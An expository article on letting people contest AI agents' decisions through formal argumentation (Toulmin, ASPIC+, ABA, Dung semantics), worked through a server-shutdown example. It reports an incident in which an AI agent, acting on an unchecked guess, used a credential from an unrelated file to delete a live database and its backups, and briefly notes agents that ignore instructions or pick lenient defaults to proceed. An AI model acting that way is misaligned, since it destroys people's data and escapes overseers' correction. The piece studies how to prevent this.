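# Argumentation dialogues as a way for people to correct AI agents' decisions

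## What it means to correct a decision by objecting to one step

An argumentation dialogue is an exchange in which participants give reasons for and against a claim and follow rules about what each may say next. Scholars studied such exchanges in the Middle Ages. The modern formal study probably began with the philosopher Charles Hamblin around 1970, and computer scientists took it up in the early 1990s (Prakken 2017, *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*). People can use these dialogues to correct AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf by running commands, editing files or sending messages. If an agent presents a decision as premises and inferences, a person who disagrees can object to the particular step that is wrong, and the system then rechecks whether the decision stands.

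Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers and plans to shut one of them down. It reasons that the log shows no queries for 90 days, that a server without queries for 90 days is unused, and that it should shut down unused servers. An engineer objects. (Call the engineer the Objector: the person who challenges an agent's decision.) The objection could be any of these:

- Someone had switched the log off for part of the 90 days.
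- The server's one job is to produce a report twice a year, so three silent months are normal for it.
- The server is under a legal hold, an order to preserve records for a court case or an investigation, and the hold forbids the shutdown.

All three objections count against the shutdown, but they call for different corrections. After hearing about the gap in the log, the agent should look for another record of traffic, and it may find none and shut the server down after all. The objection about the half-yearly report also applies to other machines, because an agent that checks only the last 90 days will misjudge any machine used once or twice a year, including the one that closes the yearly accounts. The legal hold doesn't change the agent's beliefs about usage. The server may well be idle, but the agent must not touch it until the hold ends. If an engineer says only "no", the shutdown is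 prevented, but the agent learns none of this.

SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* describes how an AI agent at the company PocketOS deleted a live database because it relied on one unchecked premise. The agent was working in a staging environment, the practice copy of a system, when a credential failed to match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held both the live database and the backups. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Someone who knew the system could probably have denied that premise in a sentence, but the agent didn't present it to anyone, and the whole run took nine seconds.

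### What other kinds of feedback leave out

Reading an explanation doesn't change the decision. Suppose the agent offers a counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. It might say that the server would have stayed on if the log had shown a single query in the past 90 days. That is true and easy to follow, but it doesn't show the engineer that the log was off. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) takes a similar view of automated decisions about people, such as hiring. It argues that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient tool for finding errors in the data and are better suited to recourse, which is guidance on how to get a different decision next time. Recourse accepts the present decision as given. Here it would mean advising the engineer to send the server a dummy query every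 couple of months, which would keep it running but leave the bad rule in place.

A decision is contestable if a person can challenge it and a successful challenge changes it. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence a successful challenge needs. They show that, for several standard explanation methods, a clash between the explanation and people's intuitions about what ought to matter reveals at most an error somewhere in the neighbourhood of the case. That error doesn't establish that this decision is wrong. They accept other grounds for reversal: equally well-supported models that disagree about the case, a wrong input value, or a neglected fact that overrules the rest. The gap in the log suggests that an input value may be wrong, while the report and the legal hold are neglected facts. The paper covers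 classifiers that judge loan applicants or exam candidates, but an agent that reads a log and applies a threshold can go wrong in the same ways.

The effect of an objection also depends on the standard of evidence. Huang and Grote distinguish between information that is enough to trigger a review and information that is enough to overturn the decision. A gap in the log justifies a review because queries may have arrived unrecorded. A valid legal hold is enough to overturn the shutdown immediately.

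People today usually control agents by approving or rejecting whole actions. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) calls a single assessment of an entire output holistic feedback, as opposed to feedback on a particular segment. If a person rejects a server shutdown without saying why, the agent could as easily conclude that it must never shut the server down as that it should ask again tomorrow. People also rarely reject individual commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of that coding agent approve 97% of requests to run them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one such request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects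 of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. This may be partly because a plan can show the agent's reasoning, but plans presumably also come up less often than commands and leave more to disagree about.

Stopping the agent without explanation tells it even less. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, worked out what a robot could infer from its off switch, which they describe as apparently a very sparse signal. They treat the person as choosing between pressing the button, which makes the robot halt and stay idle for the rest of the task, and doing nothing, which lets it carry on as planned. If the person presses the button, the robot infers that they prefer the halt. In the server case, that preference is equally consistent with the gap in the log, the half-yearly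 report and the legal hold, so the agent cannot tell which of them prompted the stop.

Another problem is that the agent in this model revises its estimate of what people want, even though an engineer who stops the shutdown because the log was off wants the same thing as the agent. The agent should learn to distrust the log, but it would instead learn to value idle servers.

People should still have the switch, because they can stop an agent before working out what is wrong, while an objection takes longer. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, some users stopped the agent before it could make a mistake, especially one that couldn't be undone.

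Rewording the prompt gives the agent more information than halting it. "Clean up unused servers, but leave anything that produces reports" would save the server. Jeon and colleagues model an instruction as the range of behaviour that fits it. On that model, the agent learns what it may do from now on, but not necessarily which part of its earlier reasoning failed. It may still treat 90 days without activity as proof that a server is unused, and shut down the one that closes the yearly accounts.

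People who work with agents already object often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to logging. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%. A language model labelled the pushback as corrections, rejections or reports of failure. These labels record how the person reacted, not which step they disputed. The rubric in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) counts a question as a correction if it doubts the agent's choice or points to a case the agent's answer does not cover, such as "Doesn't that server run the half-yearly report?" Adding information that the agent could not have had does not count as pushback, so an engineer's mention of a confidential legal hold would not be counted. In an argumentation dialogue, the hold is an objection like any other, because it bears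 on the decision even if the agent was not at fault for missing it.

A person who objects to one step of a decision locates the mistake and gives a reason for thinking it is one. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, want users to be able to identify an agent's assumptions, dispute them, and see how the objection affects the conclusion. Most explanations don't show users that effect. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe a design in which a language model writes the arguments and, after every change, a separate program called a solver recomputes which of them stand. In their example, the system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. A physician then adds that the patient has a contraindication, which may reverse the recommendation.

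### Arguments, attacks, semantics and protocols

An argument connects premises to a conclusion through one or more inferences. The agent inferred that the server was unused because the log showed no activity, and from this it concluded that it should shut the server down. The first inference is defeasible: it normally holds but can fail when more information comes to light. The philosopher John Pollock held that "all interesting reasoning outside mathematics involves defeasible steps."

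One argument attacks another when it counts against it. The gap in the log counts against a premise (undermining), the half-yearly report against the inference from no recorded activity to disuse (undercutting), and the legal hold against the conclusion (rebutting). An attacking argument can itself be attacked. For example, a colleague could attack the engineer's objection by pointing out that the hold ended last month.

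An argumentation framework is a set of arguments and the attacks between them, which one can draw as a graph with an arrow for each attack. In this field, a semantics is a rule that determines which arguments are acceptable given all the attacks, or how strong each argument is. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed in 1995 that such a rule can work without any knowledge of what the arguments are about. If a legal hold outranks a housekeeping rule, an unanswered hold defeats the argument for the shutdown. The colleague's reply defeats the hold, so the argument for the shutdown becomes acceptable again, which is called reinstatement.

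A dialogue protocol is the rules that determine which moves participants may make, what each move commits its speaker to, when the dialogue ends and who has won. Under one plausible protocol, an agent must give a reason or retract its claim when an engineer asks why the server counts as unused, and an engineer who has conceded that the log is complete must withdraw that concession before arguing that the log is incomplete.

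Prakken divides the field along this line. Research on inference examines what follows from a given body of information, which it treats as fixed and open to view. Research on dialogue deals with information that changes as people talk and that no single participant holds in full. In the server case, the agent has the log, the engineer knows about the report, and perhaps only the legal department knows about the hold. If nobody mentions the hold, even a flawless semantics will endorse the shutdown, which would be the correct conclusion from the arguments presented but the wrong decision for the company. A system can combine the two approaches by applying a semantics at each stage of a dialogue to whatever the participants have said so far. Prakken describes the work on dialogue as less advanced, a collection of separate systems with few general frameworks.

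### The case for contestable AI

The most direct proposal to use computational argumentation to correct AI systems is *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, a position paper from Imperial College London. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) observe that guidelines and some laws call for people to be able to contest automated decisions, but most AI systems produce an output, at best with an explanation, and have no way to accept a correction. They sort earlier work by what people contest, who contests it and how.

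They distinguish between contesting the output, the reasoning behind it and the model as a whole. Their example is a bank that grants loans only to applicants in continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. A refused applicant can contest the output without knowing the reasons for it. An applicant who can see the rules, and whose breaks were parental leave, can contest the reasoning by objecting that the rule is biased against people who take such leave. A regulator can contest the model by objecting to its definition of continuous employment, without referring to any applicant. Similarly, the engineer can object to turning off this server, to inferring from this server's silence that it is unused, or to using a 90-day window for any server. Contestability is local when a successful challenge changes one case and global when it also changes later cases.

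Leofante and colleagues set aside challenges to a particular input as trivial because they do not require changing the model. This is reasonable for a loan form, where someone only has to correct a field and run the model again. It fits agents less well, because an agent chooses which logs to read and how far to trust them, so a faulty input may result from its own judgment. The objection about the gap in the server's log challenges an input of this kind.

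In the literature they reviewed, the challengers are all human: the people subject to a decision, their representatives, groups acting together, professionals and regulators. They add that another AI system could also challenge decisions. The engineer is a professional who knows things the agent doesn't, so the server case is easier than the loan case. Huang and Grote assume the challenger is a layperson, who may need expert help to use the information.

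Methods in the earlier work include public participation in design, outside oversight, operation logs and explanations. Leofante and colleagues want a system that can explain itself, a challenger who can give grounds for objecting, a way for the system to redress what the challenger has shown to be wrong, and a way for the two to interact. They argue that computational argumentation is "ideally and uniquely suited" to cover all four. They support this with separate lines of research that each cover a part, and they grant that complete systems will take considerable engineering and that other formal techniques could help. This makes a better case that argumentation is suited to the task than that it is uniquely suited.

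Freiesleben and colleagues raise a practical difficulty with Algocate, an earlier tool that generates evidence for and against a decision. It requires a complete logical specification of the norms behind the decision and an ordering of arguments by strength, and few organisations could write either. Language models reduce this work because they can draft arguments from ordinary text. But as Mirsky and colleagues point out, the formal guarantees then hold only to the extent that the drafted arguments are accurate and complete.

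Leofante and colleagues also distinguish contestability from corrigibility, which concerns how human overseers can correct AI systems that might have incentives to ignore instructions or manipulate their users. An objection works by changing the balance of reasons, so an engineer who objects can lose the argument. An overseer who needs the agent to stop should be able to stop it without having to win an argument.

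### Four conditions for the channel to work

An objection corrects an agent only if four conditions hold, and any one of them can fail while the other three are in order.

A person can object to a faulty step only if the agent's argument includes it. If the agent writes only that the server is unused and should therefore be shut down, without mentioning the log it relied on, an engineer who knows the log has a gap has no premise about the log to deny.

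An objection can correct a decision only if the protocol admits it before the dialogue closes and the semantics gives it enough weight to affect the outcome. A system could record the half-yearly report accurately and still accept the shutdown because several other arguments favour it.

An objection can correct a decision only if the verdict controls what the agent does. An agent might concede the point and shut the server down anyway, or its stated argument might have had little to do with the decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated argument reflects what produced the decision. It needs checking, as the PocketOS agent's confession shows. The agent named a plausible faulty premise, but it wrote the confession after the deletion, and the text alone is not enough to establish that the premise caused it.

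Finally, the person has to find the fault. Vasileiou and colleagues leave open how easily people can find and correct mistakes, and whether inspecting an argument takes longer than doing the work unaided. The testers in Anthropic's experiment let through about 86% of the dangerous commands. They saw only the commands, not arguments for them, so the figure does not apply directly here, but a clear argument with one false premise could also make a reader less suspicious.

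## Breaking a decision into premises and inferences that can be attacked

A person can object to one step of a decision only if they can tell the steps apart. In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed dividing an argument into six parts. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) traces how AI researchers took up the idea. Toulmin's example is about a man called Harry. The last column applies the same division to the agent's claim about the server.

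| Part | Toulmin's example | The server |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | The server is unused |
| Grounds (Toulmin's "data") | Harry was born in Bermuda | The log shows no queries for 90 days |
| Warrant: the general rule behind the step | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | Servers without queries for 90 days are generally unused |
| Backing: the reason to trust the warrant | The nationality statutes | The company's experience with idle servers |
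| Qualifier: how firmly the claim follows | Presumably | Probably |
| Rebuttal: an exception to the rule | His parents were aliens | Its job comes up only twice a year |

The grounds of a second argument are the claim "the server is unused." Its warrant is the rule that the agent should shut down unused servers.

Toulmin separated the grounds from the warrant because they have different roles, though a standard logical analysis would treat both as premises. The grounds are about this server, while the warrant covers every server the agent looks after. An engineer can therefore accept the evidence but reject the inference by saying, "Yes, the log shows no queries, but that doesn't mean nobody needs the machine."

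The backing shows what sort of evidence could overturn a warrant. Toulmin compared three warrants that look alike but have different backing. "A whale will be a mammal" rests on taxonomy, "a Bermudan will be a Briton" on law, and "a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim" on statistics. In the server case, usage figures could discredit the 90-day rule but not the rule about shutting down unused servers, because that rule is company policy.

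Toulmin also distinguished grounds from the absence of an exception. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British, while his parents not being aliens only removes one reason for doubt. On this view, the agent may draw its conclusion without first ruling out every exception. This is practical, but someone else then has to know about the half-yearly report and mention it.

Toulmin used "rebuttal" loosely. Verheij finds five statements that a person could dispute in a rebuttal: the grounds, the claim, the warrant, the step from these grounds to this claim, and the application of the warrant to this case. A system that recomputes decisions needs to identify which of the five the person is disputing.

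### The server decision in ASPIC+

ASPIC+ is a framework for specifying the premises and inferences in an argument and which of them can be attacked. It grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) is a tutorial on it. The designer of a system supplies a knowledge base and a set of rules. The knowledge base contains axioms, which can't be attacked, and ordinary premises, which can. Strict rules, written with →, guarantee their conclusion if their inputs are true. Defeasible rules, written with ⇒, only create a presumption in favor of their conclusion. Each defeasible rule can have a name, so that someone can argue that the rule doesn't apply.

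An argument is a tree with premises as its leaves and the final conclusion as its root. Each part of the tree that ends in an intermediate conclusion is an argument too, called a sub-argument. The agent's case for the shutdown looks like this:

- A1: the log is complete (ordinary premise)
- A2: the log contains no queries (ordinary premise)
- A3: A1, A2 → no queries arrived
- A4: A3 ⇒ the server is unused (rule d1)
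- A5: A4 ⇒ shut the server down (rule d2)

The notation shows that the gap contradicts A1, which the agent never stated, and not A2, since a log that was switched off still contains no queries.

In ASPIC+, undermining means concluding the opposite of an ordinary premise, undercutting means concluding that a defeasible rule doesn't apply, and rebutting means concluding the opposite of something that a defeasible rule produced. The engineer's three objections have these targets:

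- "The log is not complete" undermines the argument at A1. The agent can go on believing A2.
- "The server only produces a half-yearly report ⇒ d1 does not apply" (rule d3) undercuts it at A4. The agent can go on believing that no queries arrived.
- "The server is under a legal hold ⇒ do not shut it down" (rule d4) rebuts it at A5. The agent can go on believing that the server is unused.

Undermining and rebutting attacks fail if the sub-argument under attack ranks strictly above the attacker, while undercutting attacks succeed whatever the ranking. ASPIC+ leaves the ranking to the designer, whose choice affects how much an objector can achieve. A system that ranks its own logs above anything a user tells it would dismiss the objection about the gap. It could not dismiss the objection about the half-yearly report this way and would have to argue against it, for example by producing evidence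 that the server also does other work.

Modgil and Prakken discuss two ways of ranking whole arguments. The last-link principle compares only the last defeasible rules in each argument, while the weakest-link principle compares all the defeasible rules and ordinary premises. In one example, a library may deny access to people who misbehave but not to professors, and a professor is snoring. Suppose the rule about misbehaviour outranks the rule about professors, but the evidence of snoring and the inference from snoring to misbehaviour are both weak. The library may then exclude the professor under the last-link principle but not under the weakest-link principle. Some researchers prefer the last-link principle here because the real conflict is between the two access rules. A second example has the same structure but concerns a factual question, whether a fitness enthusiast born in Scotland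 likes whisky. The weakest-link principle seems better in this case because doubt about the early steps should carry through to the conclusion.

The server argument mixes both kinds of reasoning, since d1 is a generalisation about servers and d2 is a company rule. Suppose d4 outranks d2, but the engineer has only heard a rumour of the legal hold, so that premise ranks below A1 and A2. Under the last-link principle, the argument from the legal hold defeats the argument for shutdown outright. Under the weakest-link principle, neither argument outranks the other, so each defeats the other and the dispute is unresolved. The last-link result is more cautious when a mistake could destroy evidence.

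The step from A1 and A2 to A3 is strict, so nobody can attack it. If the engineer finds a query in the firewall's records, they have to attack a premise instead. This requires a reversed version of the strict rule, called a transposition: if a query arrived and the log contains none, the log is not complete. Without the transposition, the engineer's premise cannot attack A3. If that premise also ranks above A3, A3's attack on it fails, and the system accepts both that a query arrived and that none did. Modgil and Prakken report a proof that conclusions remain consistent if the strict rules include their transpositions, the axioms are consistent and the ranking meets certain reasonable conditions.

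These guarantees don't protect the objector from a badly designed system. If a designer enters "the log is complete" as an axiom, or writes d1 as a strict rule, the engineer can't attack the premise or rule they need to challenge.

### Assumptions as the only targets

In assumption-based argumentation (ABA), an argument can be attacked only on its assumptions, not on its rules. The designer marks certain sentences as assumptions and gives each a contrary, a sentence that counts against it. *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* calls the contrary a "handle" for opening debate. One argument attacks another if it concludes the contrary of an assumption that the other relies on, so an argument that uses no assumptions cannot be attacked.

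In ABA, the shutdown could rest on three assumptions: the log is complete, any work the server does would show up within 90 days, and nothing forbids the shutdown. The gap in the log, the half-yearly report and the legal hold each establish the contrary of one assumption. The engineer can read a list of three assumptions, which is simpler than inspecting a tree. Software can also work directly with sets of assumptions, which saves computation by avoiding repeated work where arguments overlap.

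The drawback is that the designer has to foresee where exceptions might arise. If the designer left out the assumption that nothing forbids the shutdown, the hold has no direct target. In ASPIC+, the engineer could rebut the conclusion without that assumption if d2 was defeasible.

ABA and ASPIC+ are closely related. Modgil and Prakken reconstruct a common form of ABA within ASPIC+ using only ordinary premises and strict rules. Čyras, Fan and colleagues, in *Assumption-Based Argumentation*, point out that ABA can express defeasible rules and some preferences without extra machinery. For cases that need more, Čyras and Toni (2016), in *ABA+*, build preferences into the attacks. An attack on a preferred assumption can then be reversed, so that it counts against the attacker, whereas in ASPIC+ it would fail.

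Modgil and Prakken question a related shortcut, writing "normally" rules as implications in classical logic with an added premise that things are normal. A classical implication "if A, then B" also holds in reverse as "if not B, then not A", so "men normally have no beard" would yield "people with beards are normally not men". ABA rules avoid this problem because they run in only one direction, but for the same reason an ABA system can accept contradictory conclusions unless its designer adds the necessary reversed rules.

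### A template for arguments about what to do

Neither framework specifies what the rules should contain, and rule d2, which goes from "unused" to "shut it down", omits a lot. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) starts with an old pattern of reasoning about action. For example, someone has to be in London at 4.15, the 2.30 train arrives at 4.15, and so they will catch the 2.30. A person can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because there may be another way to get there, a more important goal, or a bad side effect.

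Their remedy is an argument scheme, a standard pattern of defeasible reasoning that comes with critical questions for testing it. Its five elements are the present circumstances, an action, the new circumstances the action would lead to, the goal they would realise, and the value that goal promotes. For the server, the present circumstances are that no queries arrive, the action is the shutdown, and the new circumstances are that the machine is off. The goal is to stop paying for it, and the value is economy.

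Separating result, goal and value matters because each allows different alternatives. Atkinson and colleagues imagine a man in Liverpool whose friend is about to leave London for Australia. If he only wants to reach London by half past four, he could drive instead of taking the train. If he wants to see his friend, he could go straight to Heathrow. If he wants to honour the friendship, a phone call and an apology may be enough.

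The full scheme has sixteen critical questions. Here are six of them in plain words, each with an objection that it could bring out:

- Are the circumstances as described? The log was off for three weeks.
- Would the action have the stated result? A monitoring script restarts any machine that goes down.
- Would the result realise the goal? The company has paid for the server until the end of the year.
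- Could another action realise the same goal? The company could move the report to a cheaper machine it already owns.
- Would a side effect harm another value? The shutdown would breach a legal hold.
- Would the action prevent something else worth doing? Another team needs the server as a standby next month.

An engineer thinking about traffic would probably find the gap in the log without help. The prepaid contract and the other team's plans are easier to miss, because the agent doesn't mention contracts or plans in its argument. A question can prompt the engineer to check them, although it can't supply the answer.

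Atkinson and colleagues also sort the sixteen questions by the type of dispute they raise. Four concern what is true, seven concern what is best, and five concern how the participants represent the situation, such as whether they recognise the same goals and values. A traffic record can settle whether queries arrived, but not whether saving money justifies losing a standby server.

The scheme handles the legal hold awkwardly. If breaching the hold is treated as a side effect, someone could weigh the breach against economy, but a prohibition should apply even when breaking it would save a lot of money. The scheme also lets the engineer object instead that the shutdown is not an available action. How participants should rank values is a matter for deliberation dialogues.

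Modgil and Prakken fit schemes into ASPIC+ by treating each scheme as a defeasible rule and its critical questions as pointers to possible attacks. In one of their examples, which is relevant to the engineer's own statements, a claim is presumably true if the person asserting it is in a position to know. Asking whether the person is in a position to know, or whether they made the claim, points to undermining attacks. Asking whether the person is trustworthy points to an undercutting attack. The agent can therefore question the engineer's report of the gap by the same rules that let the engineer question the log.

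People may need help arguing this way. Atkinson and colleagues built a program in which two people could argue using the scheme. They concluded that casual users would struggle with it because, without knowing the underlying theory, they couldn't tell which moves would express a given objection. The system would probably work better if it presented the critical questions in ordinary language and identified the type of attack itself.

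### Four hard cases

Van Eemeren and Verheij observe in *Argumentation Theory in Formal and Computational Perspective* that people often leave premises out and that readers can usually supply them. In harder cases, an analyst has to work out from the context what the speaker is committed to. If the agent writes "the log contains no queries, so the server is unused", the engineer can add the premise that the log is complete and then deny it. If the agent replies that it never relied on that premise, the engineer can undercut the inference instead, because a gap in the log is a reason not to conclude from the absence of queries that the server is unused. In both cases, the engineer deals with the omission by adding an argument.

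The repair fails if the agent doesn't mention the log. The engineer can still deny that the server is unused, but needs evidence that someone uses it, and a gap in the log doesn't show that.

A person can challenge a decision by proposing an option the agent never considered. Many older agent designs choose from a fixed library of plans, so the designer has settled the options in advance, as Atkinson and colleagues note. Suppose the engineer suggests suspending the server, which would cut most of the cost and allow a quick restart. A1 to A4 could all still be true, but the suggestion is a new argument that competes with A5, because the agent can't both suspend the server and shut it down for good.

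This too is a repair by addition, but it requires that a participant think of suspension and that the system be able to represent it. The formal version of the scheme draws actions from a finite list, so if suspension isn't on the list, someone has to add it first. The new argument also has to win the comparison. A fixed measure of what is best may not help with that, since people often work out their preferences in the course of such reasoning, as the philosopher John Searle pointed out.

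Some reasons justify a decision only when combined. Suppose the agent has four signs that the server is unused, none of which would justify a shutdown alone: the log shows no activity, nobody has logged in, the owner has left the company, and the machine's name contains "test". If the designer combines them in one rule with four premises, the engineer can defeat the whole argument by showing that the owner still works there, even if the other three signs are enough to justify the shutdown. If the designer writes four separate arguments instead, each is weak, and the framework doesn't add up their strength.

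One fix is to write a rule for every combination of signs that would be sufficient. Four signs have 15 possible combinations and ten have 1,023, so this soon becomes impractical. Rankings don't help much either, because the standard comparison in Modgil and Prakken's tutorial rates a set of premises or rules by its lowest-ranked member, so adding another weak sign can't strengthen the case. The engineer has plenty to attack here, but a successful attack may affect the decision too much or too little. Numerical strengths handle this more naturally.

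Conflicts can also involve more than two statements. The company might be able to spare any two of three backup servers but not all three. Ho and Schlobach (2025) argue in *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* that ASPIC+ and ABA don't directly express such conflicts. Ho and Schlobach use collective attacks, in which several arguments together attack another. In a language with negation, a strict rule such as "if servers one and two are off, server three must stay on" can have a similar effect.

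An agent might rely on a judgement whose steps people can't see. For example, it might give a server's activity records to a trained classifier, which returns "unused". The argument then has one premise, that the classifier labels the server unused, and one inference, from that label to the conclusion that the server is unused. Pollock analysed perception in much the same way. As Prakken recounts, an object's looking red is a defeasible reason to believe that it is red, and red lighting undercuts this reason without being evidence that the object is some other colour.

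The engineer can likewise undercut the classifier's verdict by showing that it often misclassifies servers with rare jobs, or rebut it with evidence that someone needs this one. Either could stop the shutdown, but neither would show which part of the records caused the error. An engineer who knows nothing about the classifier's error rate and has no separate information about the server has nothing to attack. The agent could list intermediate steps on request, but refuting one wouldn't correct the classifier if those steps played no part in the classification.

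## Deciding which arguments stand after an objection

Once the engineer has objected, the system holds arguments that cannot all stand, and it needs a rule for sorting them. Such rules mostly go back to one paper. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to make a precise theory of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." Take three arguments about the server:

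- A: The log shows no queries for 90 days, so the server is unused, so the agent should shut it down.
- B: The server's job runs only twice a year, so 90 days of silence don't show that it is unused.
- C: The company moved that job to another server last month, so it no longer runs here.

A is the agent's whole chain of premises and inferences. B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C stands and defeats B. B was the only argument attacking A, so C reinstates A.

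### From attacks to extensions

Dung writes an argumentation framework as a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is the set of arguments and "attacks" is a set of ordered pairs of them. Here AR is {A, B, C} and the attacks are (B, A) and (C, B). Prakken points out that each pair in "attacks" stands for an attack that succeeds, which ASPIC+ calls a "defeat". An objection that fails because of the ranking is therefore not included in "attacks".

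The definitions build on one another:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. Every framework has exactly one.
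- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

The set {A} is not admissible, because A has no answer to B. The set {C} is admissible but not complete, because it leaves out A, which C defends. The set {A, C} is complete, and it is also the grounded extension and the only preferred and stable one. Dung proved that the complete, grounded, preferred and stable semantics agree whenever the framework contains no endless chain of attacks. In a finite framework, such a chain exists only if attacks run in a circle or an argument attacks itself, so the choice among these semantics matters only in those cases.

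Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, describe how to find the grounded extension by labelling:

1. Label an argument "in" if all its attackers are "out". In the first round, only arguments without attackers qualify.
2. Label an argument "out" if an "in" argument attacks it.
3. Repeat both steps until a round adds no new label, then label whatever remains "undecided".

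In the server case, the first round labels C in and B out, and the second labels A in. In Dung's notation, F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. Here F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C}, and F({A, C}) = {A, C}. The grounded extension is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged, which in this case is {A, C}. The engineer can check the result on paper when there are only a handful of arguments.

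### When the evidence conflicts

The engineer now adds a fourth argument, D: the new server shows no trace of the job, so the move failed. C rests on a ticket that someone marked as done. C and D contradict each other, and if neither ranks higher, they attack each other.

Every argument now has an attacker, so the first round of labelling labels none of them. The grounded extension is empty and all four arguments are undecided. The two preferred extensions are {A, C}, where C protects A by attacking both B and D, and {B, D}, where D protects B by attacking C.

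| Semantics | With A, B and C | After D |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | {A, C} | ∅ |
| Complete | {A, C} | ∅, {A, C}, {B, D} |
| Preferred | {A, C} | {A, C}, {B, D} |
| Stable | {A, C} | {A, C}, {B, D} |

An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one extension, and sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of them. An agent that acts on any argument in at least one preferred extension will shut the server down, because A is in {A, C}, but an agent that acts only on arguments in the grounded extension will not. Both agents have the same evidence and graph, and differ only in how cautious they are.

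The difference also determines what the engineer must do to stop the shutdown. Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, recasts each test as a discussion between a proponent of A and an opponent. Here both discussions begin A, B, C, D, and the proponent can answer D only by repeating C. The rules for preferred semantics let the proponent, but not the opponent, repeat a move, so the proponent wins. The rules for grounded semantics forbid the proponent to repeat a move, so the opponent wins. The engineer therefore has to defeat every defence the agent can put up under the credulous policy, but needs only a draw under the grounded policy. A draw may be too easy to get, because anyone who wants to keep a useless server needs only one claim that the system cannot rank below the agent's.

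The outcome also depends on how the system classifies the objection. A retrospective on Dung's paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning: 25 years later*, uses a medical debate with almost the same graph. Argument A is for one drug because the guidelines prescribe it, B is for another because of a recent trial, C is that the trial's evidence is too weak, and D is that other experts find it sufficient. Here A and B attack each other, which produces a third preferred extension, {A, D}. If a system recorded the engineer's B as "don't shut the server down", with the same rank as A, a credulous agent could concede that the move had failed and shut the server down anyway. If B is instead recorded as undercutting the inference, an agent that concedes D must reject A.

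Requiring an argument to be in every preferred extension is less strict than requiring it to be in the grounded extension. Suppose one record shows the job moving to server 7 and another shows it moving to server 9. The records contradict each other, but each defeats B, so A is in every preferred extension even though the grounded extension is empty. Shutting down is safe if one of the records is right but not if they contradict each other because nobody kept proper records, and the graph is the same in both cases.

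Baroni and colleagues also describe a finer scale, based on an argument's labels across all the complete extensions. An argument is strongly accepted if it is always labelled in, and weakly accepted if it is in for some extensions and undecided for others but never out. In the two-destinations case, A is weakly accepted. After D is raised, A is in, out or undecided depending on the extension, which counts as borderline. A designer could let an agent suspend a server when the argument for doing so is weakly accepted, but require strong acceptance before it deletes one.

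Questions of fact may call for more caution than questions of what to do. Prakken's *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning* uses grounded semantics for the first and preferred semantics for the second. If an agent has equally good reasons to move the report to either of two spare machines, it can pick either one. But if it has equally good evidence that the job moved and that it didn't, picking one conclusion is a guess. The dispute between C and D is about a fact, so on this approach the shutdown has to wait.

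### Acting while the argument is undecided

A semantics only classifies arguments, so someone has to decide separately what the agent does when its argument is undecided. The obvious default is to leave things as they are. Suppose keeping the server for another month costs $50 and a missed report would cost $20,000. Waiting a month to find out whether the move failed is worthwhile if the chance that it did is above 0.25%. The agent has to get that probability from somewhere else, because "undecided" doesn't mean 50%.

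Leaving things as they are can also do harm. Suppose intruders are using a flaw in the same server to copy customer records, at an expected cost of $30,000 before anyone can fix the flaw. If the only choices were on and off, the agent should switch the server off even if it were certain that the move had failed. The rule "do nothing unless the argument for acting is in the grounded extension" gives the wrong answer here, because it requires a justification for acting but not for waiting. Adding "keep the server on" as a separate argument wouldn't help much. It would depend on the same dispute, so it would be undecided too, and someone would still have to compare the harms.

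In practice there are usually more than two choices. The agent could try to settle the dispute between C and D, for example by running the job on the new server. If the job runs, D is out and A is in again. If it doesn't, C is out, B is in and A is out. This one test settles all four labels, so it is a much better use of the engineer's time than arguing further about 90-day windows.

If there is no time for a test, the agent can look for a step that is acceptable whichever side is right. It could disconnect the server from the internet but leave the job running, which stops the intruders without risking the report. If no such step exists, it can ask a person, giving a deadline and saying what it will do if nobody answers.

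The people responsible for the agent should set these defaults in advance, according to how much harm each type of action or delay could do. An agent that picks its own default after seeing the arguments could choose the credulous one whenever that would let it go ahead.

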